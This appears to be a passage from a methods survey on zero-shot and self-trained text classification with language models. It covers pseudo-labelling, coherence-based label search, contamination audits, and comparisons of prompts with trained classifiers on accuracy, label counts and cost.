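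Much of the early work on self-training with pretrained models tried to improve the first labels or limit the damage from wrong ones. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) introduced iPET, which used several prompts and trained a separate copy of the model for each. In each round, every copy trained on labels that other copies had assigned, and the training sets grew fivefold. A final classifier then learned from the combined labels of all the copies. On AG News, iPET reached 87.5% without gold labels, compared with 86.9% for ordinary training on 1,000 gold labels. The best single prompt scored 79.4%, but identifying it required the test labels.

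Gera and colleagues showed that the loop also works with ready-made entailment models and at most 10,000 unlabelled texts. Two rounds of self-training raised BART's average accuracy over eight datasets from 61.9% to 71.7%. The benefit didn't always carry over to other tasks. Models self-trained on product or film reviews became worse at recognising emotions.

PESCO, by Wang, Chi and colleagues (2023), applied self-training to an embedding model. Training moved each text's vector towards the description of its pseudo-label and away from the other descriptions. PESCO also removed the sentence most relevant to the pseudo-label, for much the same reason that Gera and colleagues hid words. On DBPedia, its accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.5% in the best of five runs, close to the 99.3% of a classifier trained on gold labels. Removing a sentence requires texts with more than one, which rules out many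 social-media posts.

*Generation-driven Contrastive Self-training for Zero-shot Text Classification with Instruction-following LLM* (Zhang, Wang and Yang, 2024) introduces GenCo, in which a larger model, Alpaca-7B, helps a small one train on its own labels. Alpaca wrote continuations of short texts to make them easier to classify. It also wrote new texts to fit the small model's pseudo-labels. If the small model had labelled a story about the retirement of Starbucks' president as sports, Alpaca wrote about the story's sporting aspects, so that the training text matched the label. With 11,200 unlabelled texts from DBPedia, GenCo reached 98.3%, while Alpaca alone scored 60.6% when prompted to classify. Most of the improvement came from self-training, which raised the small model from 73.8% to 94.3% without Alpaca's help.

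All four systems report accuracy on AG News, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| System | Starting model, prompted | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| iPET (average prompt) | 69.5% | 87.5% |
| Gera and colleagues (BART) | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| PESCO | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| GenCo | 74.5% | 89.2% |

A BERT classifier trained on gold labels scored 94.2%. The systems start from different models and use different amounts of unlabelled text, so the table is better evidence that self-training helps than of which version is best. None of these zero-shot experiments involved stance.

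### A case where the training text was open to inspection

King and Flanigan (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, used self-training for a harder labelling problem and then searched the starting model's training text for the answers. They wanted to build a system that helps people with tasks such as finding restaurants and booking taxis. They worked from recorded conversations and a schema (a formal description of the available services and the details each one needs), without the labels that such systems usually learn from.

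The labelling had two subtasks. Dialogue state tracking records what the user wants, so a request for a restaurant in the south of town becomes "restaurant area = south". Act tagging records what the agent's reply does, such as asking for a price range. The conversations came from MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 dialogues that crowd workers acted out.

King and Flanigan used StarCoder, a language model trained mainly on program code, and wrote the subtasks as pieces of Python. A *direct* prompt gives the model the text and asks for the label. A *noisy-channel* prompt reverses the order. It gives the model a label and measures how probable the text is after it. By Bayes' rule,

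P(label | text) ∝ P(text | label) × P(label).

Suppose the model gives "neutral" a prior probability of 0.70 and "against" 0.12, and the post "My kids learned nothing on Zoom" is, according to the model, ten times as probable under "against" as under "neutral." The scores are then proportional to 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 for "neutral" and 0.12 × 10 = 1.20 for "against," so "against" scores higher even though it is the rarer label.

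Their program sampled several candidate labels with the direct prompt and chose among them with the noisy-channel prompt. For state tracking it used the full product, but for act tagging it worked better to leave out P(label) and so treat the candidates as equally common. The method seems to help because a direct prompt can return a common label for almost any text, while the noisy-channel score depends on every word in the text. King and Flanigan examined ten conversations by hand and found that a version with only direct prompts chose an inappropriate act in eight of them, while the noisy-channel version did so in none.

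As the program worked through the conversations, it added its earlier answers to later prompts as examples. It did this only once it had 32 answers and with at least four different labels in each prompt, to avoid a bias towards whatever label came first.

The training stage used hard expectation-maximisation, which alternates between giving each item the current model's single best label and refitting the model to those labels. The soft version instead divides each item among several labels according to their probabilities. Hard expectation-maximisation is the self-training loop without a confidence filter. King and Flanigan fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter StarCoder on labels from the 15-billion-parameter version, then used the smaller model to relabel the conversations. They needed only one round of relabelling.

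Joint goal accuracy, the measure used for state tracking, counts a turn as correct only if every recorded detail is right. The system scored 39.7%, compared with 13.1% for GPT-3.5 with a zero-shot prompt. The success rate is the share of complete conversations in which the system suggests something that fits the user's requirements and supplies all the information the user asked for.

| System | Labels used | Success rate |
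|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | None | 26.7% |
| StarCoder 15B, prompted | None | 19.6% |
| StarCoder 3B, after self-training | Pseudo-labels | 68.3% |
| StarCoder 3B, same training procedure | Gold labels | 61.7% |
| DiactTOD, a leading trained system | Gold labels | 84.2% |

The published score for GPT-3.5 was higher, at 31.2%, but its input had placeholders in place of names and numbers, and inserting those requires gold labels. King and Flanigan reran it on the plain text to make the comparison fair. It still differs from their system in the model, the prompt and the use of unlabelled conversations, so the comparison with prompted StarCoder is more informative about self-training. In that comparison, the success rate more than tripled even though the final model was smaller. Surprisingly, pseudo-labels beat gold labels under the same training procedure. King and Flanigan attribute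 this to the quality of the acts they inferred, but DiactTOD's much higher score shows that their procedure didn't get the most out of gold labels.

### What the StarCoder audit found

StarCoder's training text is public, so King and Flanigan could check it for task contamination, meaning labelled examples of the same task. They searched it for each MultiWOZ utterance, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. If at least 40% of the keywords from the utterance's label appeared within 500 characters of a match, they read the document themselves.

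They found no complete conversation with labels. For each subtask they found 42 labelled turns, less than 0.06% of the 71,522 in MultiWOZ. Some came from online discussions of bugs in dialogue software.

| Subtask | Labelled turns found | Label correct | Same pair in MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 42 | 36 | 19 |
| Act tagging | 42 | 21 | 5 |

So the act labels were wrong half the time, while most of the state labels were right.

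They also tested whether these fragments could have helped by putting the three most relevant ones into the untrained system's prompt at each turn. The success rate fell from 15.0% to 14.0%, so the fragments gave no benefit.

The audit makes it very unlikely that StarCoder learned the task from a copy of MultiWOZ with the labels beside the text. This is much better evidence than most claims of unsupervised learning have. But the search would have missed paraphrased or shortened utterances, and labels stored in a separate file or more than 500 characters from the text. It also wasn't designed to find labelled conversations from other datasets with similar services, which could teach much the same skill. And it counted only labelled turns, so StarCoder may have been trained on many of the conversations without labels.

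The prompt experiment is weaker evidence than the count, because showing the fragments again would also not have helped a model that had already learned everything in them. King and Flanigan say the ideal test would be to train another StarCoder without the contaminated text, which was too expensive. The audit also doesn't cover GPT-3.5, because its training text is not public. But if GPT-3.5 had seen labelled MultiWOZ data, that should have helped the baseline rather than King and Flanigan's own system.

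### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues took a different approach, which they call internal coherence maximisation. It judges a whole set of labels at once. A good set is one in which the model can predict each label from the others. The score for a set D of texts x(i) with labels y(i) is

U(D) = α × Σ log P(y(i) | x(i), all the other labelled texts) − I(D),

where I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

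The first term, mutual predictability, is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gives each label when shown the others. Suppose four posts have labels that follow the writers' stance, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9. The sum is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels are arbitrary and the model can only guess between two options, the sum falls to 4 × log 0.5 = −2.77. But if all four posts have the same label, the model may predict each one with a probability of 0.98, giving −0.08, the highest score of the three.

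Checking for contradictions is meant to rule out this useless solution. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be right, and reply A cannot be better than reply B while B is better than A. For stance, a researcher could pair each post with both "close the schools" and "keep the schools open", and not allow the label "for" on both.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

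1. Give random labels to a few texts, typically eight.
2. Pick a text, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of the labels involved and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T).
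5. Lower T, called the temperature, and repeat.

The algorithm accepts a loss of 5 with probability 0.61 at the initial temperature of 10, but with probability 0.08 at a temperature of 2. Accepting such losses early lets the search escape from a poor start. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues turned each task into true-or-false questions. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model judged whether a solution was correct. For TruthfulQA, it judged whether an answer was true, and for Alpaca, which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. In a fourth task, it judged which of two blog posts a man had written. They used Llama 3.1 models without chat training, the 8-billion-parameter version for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the rest. The table shows accuracy with a bare prompt and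 with labels from each of three sources.

| Task | Bare prompt | GPT-4o's labels | Labels from the search | Gold or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On Alpaca, the human labels came from one annotator per example, while the test labels were the majority vote of four, so the search beat noisy human labels rather than gold ones. The GPT-4o column shows distillation, where one model trains on another's labels. GPT-4o answered each question ten times, and the majority answer became the pseudo-label. Distillation worked fairly well but was always worse than the search, even though GPT-4o had received extensive human feedback. These results are weak evidence about small classifiers, because the trained models had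 8 or 70 billion parameters.

Scattered errors may not always do the least harm. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues added random errors to gold labels until they were exactly as accurate as the labels from the search. When they put each set into long prompts, the labels from the search worked better. They suspect that these labels agree more closely with the model's own understanding of the task. This agreement helps only if the model's understanding matches the annotators'.

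They also built a task on which the method had to fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was asked only which poem was better. The search did no better than guessing. The sun rule is like an annotation convention. If annotators count every shared headline as neutral, labels that count each one as support can be just as coherent, and the unlabelled posts contain no evidence of which convention the annotators used. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, apply the same algorithm to moral judgement, where a coherent set of labels could likewise reflect a view that the annotators don't share.

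### How Wen and colleagues dealt with possible exposure

The four reasons that Wen and colleagues give for worrying less about contamination are of unequal strength.

They noted that Llama did little better than guessing with a bare prompt. However, their method assumes that a model can contain information that a bare prompt fails to bring out, and that information could include memorised labels. They also changed the format of GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which makes exact recall less useful, but a model that has memorised which answers TruthfulQA lists as correct could still use that information to judge them true or false.

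They cited research in which Qwen models improved on benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, apparently because of leaked data, while Llama models did not. That is relevant, but it doesn't show that Llama had never seen these two datasets, which had been public since 2021.

Their best evidence comes from a separate experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet. They used the method to train a model that scores chatbot replies, then used its scores to train a chat assistant. The training data was not in Claude's pretraining text. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. This suggests that the method can work without exposure to the labels, but it doesn't show how much exposure contributed to the TruthfulQA score.

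### Critiques from 2026

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether the elaborate search was necessary by comparing it with simpler methods, such as giving the model examples with random labels or feeding its answers back into the prompt. On Alpaca, prompting with one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of the accuracy achieved with gold labels in the prompt. On GSM8K, random labels gave about 61% accuracy and gold labels about 68%. Training on the model's first answers, after removing contradictions, nearly matched training on gold labels for both datasets. So coming close to gold-label accuracy on these tasks is less remarkable than it first appears.

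They also found that the original prompts ended with an unnecessary space. Llama usually treats a space as part of the next word, so the extra one may have lowered the scores for bare prompts. On the gender task, their own bare prompt scored about 75%, not 65%, so self-training had much less room to improve the score.

Their most important finding for a claim of unsupervised learning is that the consistency rules for TruthfulQA relied on groups of answers that share the same gold label. For example, one group contains several wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. If the model confidently labels one of them false, the rule makes it label the others false too. The grouping therefore revealed something about the hidden labels, which may account for part of the 90.9%.

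Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the search results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required gold labels. The search also took hours for 256 examples on four powerful graphics processors, while a simpler method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

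More data widened the gap between gold labels and the simple unsupervised methods. With the full training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca, over ten times larger than those Wen and colleagues used, training on gold labels gained about 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to nearly chance level. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test the original search at this scale. Wen and colleagues had similarly found that 5,000 human labels were better on average than labels from their method for Claude 4 Sonnet.

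These datasets are also unusually convenient, with balanced classes and a definite answer to every question. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) built datasets without these advantages and found that none of the methods it tested was reliable. In place of the original search, it tested a method that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's labels back into its prompts.

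One of their datasets contains political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods still sorted the statements by leaning, which was more prominent to the model. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, helped only partly. A model might likewise sort the school-closure posts by party or tone. These posts are also unbalanced, with 70% neutral, and many have no clear stance.

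### What self-training adds, and what it inherits

A fair test of self-training compares the final system with the same starting model using the best prompt available without labels. A weak prompt makes self-training look better than it is, as the gender task shows. The gains on this comparison are often large. They come from adapting the model to the kind of text and the set of labels, and from making its answers agree with one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes such methods as a form of regularisation that favours labellings that can be described briefly. This can remove haphazard errors, but it can't supply a convention the model has never learned.

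Self-training also can't remove exposure. If the starting model has memorised gold labels, it will reproduce some of them as pseudo-labels, and the next model will learn from them even if its own pretraining text didn't contain those labels. Selecting pseudo-labels by confidence can make this worse. Suppose the starting model has memorised the labels of 1,000 of the 5,000 posts and is right on 75% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If it is most confident on the memorised posts, keeping the top 1,000 gives the same training set as 1,000 gold labels, even though the researcher has used none.

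Earlier exposure to labelled texts can raise a model's test score even if the model has never seen the test items. Researchers often take a benchmark's training portion, delete the labels and use the texts as unlabelled data, as King and Flanigan did. Those labels may have been public for years. A model that has memorised them can reproduce them as pseudo-labels, and training on these can raise the score.

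## Comparing a prompt with a classifier trained on labels

A researcher who is willing to label some of the posts about closing schools can train a classifier on them instead of prompting a model. Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023 that prompted models could rival crowd workers at labelling text, while Bucher and Martini found in 2024 that small models trained on labels still clearly outperformed prompted ones. These findings seem to disagree, but they can both be true because the studies compared prompted models with different alternatives. A prompted model may agree with experts as often as crowd workers do and still do worse than a classifier trained on thousands of the experts' decisions.

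### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The researcher should test both systems on the same texts and score them with the same metric. If a system is right about 89% of the time, its accuracy on a sample of 500 texts typically varies by about 1.4 points from one sample to the next. So if the prompted model labels 500 texts and the classifier labels 2,000, a difference of a point or two could easily be due to chance. When both label the same texts, the researcher can count those that only one of them got right, which removes much of the noise.

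A trained classifier learns the annotators' rules from examples, so a fair prompt should include the label definitions from the codebook.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. A published classifier is usually the best of many versions, while the prompt it is compared with may be a first draft. Other comparisons use a carefully revised prompt and a classifier trained with default settings.

The number of labels, including any used to choose settings, determines which question the comparison answers. Someone who already has a classifier wants to know whether a prompt can match one trained on all the available labels, while someone starting from nothing wants to know whether it can match one trained on the few hundred labels they can afford. A prompt may match the classifier trained on a few hundred labels but fall short of the one trained on all of them.

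### Prompts against 46 published results

Šuppa and Kopčan held most of these factors fixed in a comparison published in November 2026. They chose 24 papers from four language-processing conference series and replaced each paper's predictor with Jev, the typed decision model. They kept each paper's test split and metric, and took the wording of the question from its prompt or annotation guidelines, quoting the label definitions word for word. They chose the papers before seeing any output and fixed each question before running it on test items. Jev's prompts contained no labelled examples. The comparison covered 46 English test sets with published scores.

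They counted Jev as matching a published method if it scored higher or at most half a point lower.

| Test sets | Jev matched the published method |
|---|---|
| All | 12 of 46 |
| Published method not trained on the paper's labels | 8 of 8 |
| Published method trained on the paper's labels | 4 of 38 |
| Two possible labels | 5 of 6 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 0 of 5 |

The prompt's wins over untrained methods on all eight test sets are little evidence of how it compares with trained classifiers. Six of those test sets are about whether an answer or a summary is factually correct. In another, which is about whether a chat model refused a request, the published method was also a prompted language model. Of the four comparisons with trained methods, two were with methods that had learned from only a few labelled examples. The other two were with fully trained classifiers, one for identifying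 the role of each sentence in a biomedical abstract and one for sorting computer science abstracts into seven fields.

Jev was not an especially weak choice of model. In 30 of the test sets, the papers had also prompted a language model, and Jev matched or beat it on 22 of them. Typed decision models from three other vendors had the same kind of outcome as Jev on 37 to 41 of 45 test sets.

Šuppa and Kopčan picked 15 of the 24 papers because they were likely to be hard cases, so 12 in 46 is not a success rate to expect elsewhere. They did not test for contamination, so exposure to the labelled data may have contributed to some of the 12 matches. Exposure is unlikely to explain the 34 shortfalls, since it would normally raise Jev's score.

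### Annotation conventions as a cause of error

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause to each of the 34 shortfalls. The most common, on 18 test sets, was an annotation convention. Four shortfalls came from very large sets of labels with uninformative names, and eleven had other or unclear causes. The last came from Jev rounding its probabilities to two decimals. The right answer sometimes got a probability of exactly zero, which broke a method that depended on very small probabilities.

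One of the 18 is a hate-speech dataset with six categories, including "Incitement to Violence". The annotators also used this label for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, which the name does not suggest. Jev applied the label according to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 test posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. Even if all 85 were correct, Jev would have missed 65, so its F1 for this class could not exceed about 0.72.

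The count of 18 is a judgement. A language model drafted the causes, and one of the researchers checked them and changed 7 of the 34. To test the explanation more directly, Šuppa and Kopčan took 65 sentences that state a convention from improved versions of the questions and added them to the original questions. After calibration, scores rose by 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points for the full improved versions.

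The sentences helped much more on EZ-STANCE, the stance dataset, where those from three runs of the improvement procedure added 9.6, 9.2 and 1.6 points. Writing down the rule for "neutral" may therefore help more than average with the school-closure posts.

Stating a rule in the prompt is not always enough, though. In a dataset about the order of events in news stories, annotators chose "vague" unless they were 80% confident of a specific order. Jev scored 54.4 with the original question, which included this rule, and 62.4 with a shorter question that omitted it, combined with a small classifier fitted to Jev's answers. The labelled examples were probably a better guide to how the annotators had applied the rule than the rule itself.

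### What 500 labels add

Šuppa and Kopčan then tested how much 500 training labels and a validation set would help on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. They compared three ways of using the labels.

The first was to optimise the questions. A language model proposes new versions of a question after seeing misclassified examples, and Jev answers each version. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then learns to predict the gold label from Jev's probabilities. After four rounds, the version that scores best on the validation set is kept if it improves the score by at least a point. Jev's weights never change, but the regression is fitted to gold labels, so the combined system is a trained classifier.

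The second was to fine-tune an encoder, usually RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3-large. The third was to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with LoRA. This technique leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

W + s × BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and s is a constant. With r = 16, as in this experiment, a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 needs 160,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million.

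They measured each method by the share of the gap it closed:

share = (score − prompt's score) / (published score − prompt's score).

On EZ-STANCE, for example, the optimised questions raised Jev's score from 60.7 to 77.0, which closed 80% of the gap to the published score of 81.2 (16.3 of 20.5 points).

| Method | Gold labels | EZ-STANCE macro-F1 | Median share of gap closed | Matched published method |
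|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, prompt only | None | 60.7 | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| Jev, calibrated | 400 | 62.0 | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Jev, optimised questions | 500 + validation | 77.0 | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 500 + validation | 69.8 | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 500 + validation | 79.5 | 97% | 6 of 13 |
| Published method | Full training set | 81.2 | 100% | – |

LoRA performed best, but its model was over 60 times larger than the encoders, so size may explain as much of the advantage as the technique does. The optimised questions and the encoder performed about equally overall after Šuppa and Kopčan excluded one task on which the encoder's training was unstable. The optimised questions were clearly better on stance.

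The validation sets contained another 376 to 1,000 labels, so each method needed between 876 and 1,500 labels in total. The results for optimised questions may also be too favourable, because Šuppa and Kopčan developed the procedure on eight of the 13 tasks and saw the test scores on those tasks while doing so. On the five tasks they added afterwards, the median was again 72%, though results ranged from 33% to 106%.

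### Naive Bayes and the question of memorised reviews

A trained classifier doesn't have to be a neural network. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, compared prompted language models with Naive Bayes, a much older method based on word counts. In its ordinary form, it gives class c the score

log P(c) + Σ log P(w | c),

where the sum runs over the words w in the text, as if each word occurred independently of the others. They used a variant called Complement Naive Bayes, which estimates word frequencies from the texts outside each class and picks the class whose outsiders resemble the text least. It trains in under a second on an ordinary processor.

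The classifiers in the table had about 10,000 training labels for each of the first three datasets. The figures are accuracies.

| Model | Amazon reviews (2 classes) | AG News (4) | 20 Newsgroups (20) | Financial news (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 88.2% | 89.1% | 71.2% | 81.7% |
| DistilBERT, trained | 93.5% | 90.6% | 67.2% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 97.2% | 93.3% | 76.3% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B, zero-shot | 97.8% | 89.0% | 71.8% | 73.0% |
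| Qwen3.6-27B, few-shot | 98.0% | 88.4% | 73.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B), zero-shot | 98.0% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 63.6% |

The near-equality on AG News is uncertain because Naive Bayes labelled all 2,000 test stories and the prompted models labelled only 500. In another experiment in the same paper, the gap was wider, with Naive Bayes at 85.6% and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen at 88.8%, probably because both scores cover the same 500 stories. The paired significance test gave p = 0.07, which fits a difference of about 3 points much better than one of 0.1 points.

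Sada and colleagues suspected that the prompted models did well on Amazon reviews partly because they had seen this old public benchmark in training. They therefore repeated the comparison on a financial news dataset they considered less likely to be contaminated, with the labels bearish, bullish and neutral. This time Naive Bayes won by 8.7 points. They point out that any remaining contamination would have helped the language models, so memorisation can't explain this result.

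That argument rules out memorisation as the reason the models lost on financial news, but it doesn't show that memorisation is why they won on Amazon reviews. The financial dataset is also public, and Sada and colleagues did not measure the models' exposure to either dataset.

The two tasks differ in several other ways that could produce the same reversal. The financial labels concern the direction of a market rather than the tone of a text. They also include a neutral class, whose boundary with the other two depends on the annotators. Naive Bayes could learn that boundary from labelled examples, while the zero-shot model had only the prompt. The size of the gap isn't unusual. The zero-shot model's accuracy was 89% of the trained classifier's, close to the median of 86% that Šuppa and Kopčan found for Jev against published methods.

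Naive Bayes, which uses only words and pairs of words, classified 81.7% of the financial dataset correctly. The wording must therefore reveal a good deal about the labels, although Sada and colleagues chose the dataset partly because its labels "resist surface-word shortcuts". On Amazon reviews, the small DistilBERT model beat Naive Bayes by 5 points with the same labels, which suggests that word counts miss part of what makes a review positive. This probably also explains some of the prompted models' advantage on those reviews.

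Exposure may still explain part of the Amazon score. To isolate its effect, an experiment would have to keep the task and the labelling rule the same and change only whether the model could have seen the reviews.

### Break-even label counts

The break-even label count is the number of training labels a classifier needs to do as well as a prompt. Researchers estimate it by training the classifier on larger and larger subsets of the labelled data until its score matches the prompt's.

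Suppose a prompt has a macro-F1 of 0.62 on the school-closure posts, and classifiers trained on 100, 250 and 500 labels score 0.48, 0.57 and 0.64. The break-even count, where the classifier matches the prompt, lies between 250 and 500 labels. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels, the break-even count is roughly 400.

Sada and colleagues found that Naive Bayes needed about 10,000 labels to match the prompted 27-billion-parameter Qwen on 20 Newsgroups. On AG News, Naive Bayes approached the prompt's accuracy with about the same number of labels. On Amazon reviews, it did not reach the prompt's accuracy within the 10,000 labels they used.

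A better classifier needs far fewer labels to match a prompt. In *Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research*, Wang, Qu and Ye (2024) trained RoBERTa-large on 200, 500 and 1,000 labels and compared it with GPT-4o. The last column gives GPT-4o's best result from prompts with zero, one or two examples per class.

| Task | Classes | 200 labels | 1,000 labels | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, best prompt |
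|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic news | 2 | 71.1% | 73.9% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| Party manifestos | 8 | 53.9% | 58.2% | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| New Zealand parliament | 8 | 49.0% | 61.7% | 41.0% | 41.3% |

With eight topics, a classifier needed fewer than 200 training labels to beat the prompt. With two classes, a prompt with two examples of each did as well as a classifier trained on 1,000 labels. Each classifier also used 300 validation labels. The test sets have only 300 to 382 texts, so differences of a few points are uncertain. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a classifier would probably need more labels to match a stronger one.

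On EZ-STANCE, the encoder that Šuppa and Kopčan trained on 500 labels scored 9 points higher than Jev with its original prompt. The encoder therefore probably needed fewer than 500 labels to match that prompt, not counting the validation set. It would need more labels to match a prompt with a better definition of "neutral" than to match the original.

### Classes that a prompt misses

An average score can hide a class that a prompt gets almost entirely wrong. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared trained classifiers with prompted models on the Global Terrorism Database, in which human coders assign each incident to one or more of nine attack types. The classifiers learned from 170,623 incidents before 2017, while the prompted models received a zero-shot prompt listing the nine types. All the models classified the same 2,000 later incidents.

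| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 for "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT, trained | 79.70% | 0.708 | 0.65 |
| Confli-mBERT, trained | 75.80% | 0.580 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, zero-shot | 65.85% | 0.602 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 60.95% | 0.526 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, zero-shot | 56.45% | 0.492 | 0.09 |

On bombings, Gemini had an F1 of 0.95, about the same as the trained classifiers. News reports of bombings usually contain words such as "bomb" or "explosion", and the coders used the label in its ordinary sense. "Unknown" is a residual category for incidents that the coders could not place. A model can't infer from the name how much evidence the coders required before choosing another type. The trained classifiers had learned this convention from thousands of examples. Gemini might have done better with a prompt that explained the coders' rule.

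Meher's conclusion that no zero-shot model matched any trained one holds for accuracy but not for macro-F1. Gemini had a slightly higher macro-F1 than Confli-mBERT, which did poorly on rare types such as hijackings. Meher used relatively cheap commercial models from early 2026, so the overall gap may be smaller now, although a better model would still have to guess what the coders meant by "Unknown".

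### Where prompting matches or wins

Prompting works best when annotators use a label in roughly its ordinary sense. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine prompted models with trained classifiers on 14 test sets in English and South Slavic languages such as Croatian and Serbian. The prompts briefly described the labels but gave no examples. On average, GPT-5 and GPT-4o ranked above the trained classifiers, which came third.

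The best case for prompting was sentiment in parliamentary speeches, where only two of the nine prompted models did consistently worse than a classifier trained on 13,000 labelled sentences. Trained classifiers beat most of the prompted models at identifying a text's topic or genre (such as news, opinion or promotion). Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute this to label sets that depend on specific guidelines. Šuppa and Kopčan give the same explanation for most of Jev's shortfalls.

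Language models supplied the training labels for both topic classifiers, so the classifiers' success is weak evidence about the value of gold labels.

Most of the test sets are not public, so the model is less likely to have seen them. The exception is sentiment, whose test sets have been public since 2023. Prompting did best on sentiment, and exposure may have helped, but sentiment is also the simplest of the tasks.

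Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a related division in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*. Trained encoders did best when recognisable patterns in the text indicate the class, and language models did best when the task requires deeper understanding or knowledge of the world. Classifying stance may involve both, since a slogan is an easy pattern to learn but recognising sarcasm about school closures requires some knowledge of the debate.

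### Cost and speed

A trained classifier costs more to build than a prompted model but less to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) measured the running costs of three trained encoders, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at January 2026 prices. The encoders were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labels.

| Dataset | Best encoder, macro-F1 | Best prompted model, macro-F1 | Encoders, cost per million texts | Prompted models, cost per million texts |
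|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG News | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

These figures exclude the cost of labelling, which is usually the largest expense in a small project. For short texts like those in SST-2, the cheapest prompt costs about $185 more per million texts than an encoder. If 500 labels cost $250, they would pay for themselves only after about 1.35 million texts. At the median price that Šuppa and Kopčan paid for Jev, 5 cents per thousand items, the break-even point would be nearly 6 million texts. For 5,000 posts about school closures, either prompt would cost a dollar or less, so running costs shouldn't affect the decision.

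Meher's cost comparison also leaves out labelling. Training Confli-mBERT cost $5 to $15 in computing, while classifying the whole database with one commercial model would have cost $17 to $85. But the training used incidents that human coders had already labelled, and someone without those labels would have to pay for them first.

Speed matters more for large collections. In the South Slavic comparison, a trained classifier took 0.02 seconds per speech, while most prompted models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, or 30 to 70 times as long. GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. Without parallel requests, at 1.4 seconds each, 5,000 posts would take about two hours and 10 million more than five months.

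A researcher can use a classifier that takes little compute for the texts it labels with high confidence, and send the rest to a language model. On Amazon reviews, Sada and colleagues reached 97.2% accuracy by sending 43% of the texts to the model, compared with 97.8% for the model alone. On AG News, sending 24% gave 89.6%, slightly better than either system alone. However, they compared confidence thresholds on the test texts, so the small advantage on AG News may be luck.

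Hosted models also make results harder to reproduce. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed. A vendor can also replace or withdraw a model at any time, so anyone using a hosted model should save its answers. A downloaded classifier avoids both problems.

### Choosing an approach

The table gives a reasonable starting point. The label counts are approximate because they depend on the model and the task, and they exclude the labels needed for a final test. A label is "plain" if its name is enough to show how to apply it.

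| Labels available for building | Type of label | Number of classes | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | Up to about 10 | A zero-shot prompt |
| None | Depends on conventions, or includes a residual class | Up to about 10 | A prompt with the codebook's rules, followed by a check of each class |
| None | Names carry little meaning | Hundreds | Collect labels, and use a prompt only to suggest candidates |
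| Up to about 200 | Plain | 2 or 3 | A prompt, with the labels used to check it or as examples |
| Up to about 200 | Depends on conventions | About 8 or more | Compare a prompt with a small trained encoder |
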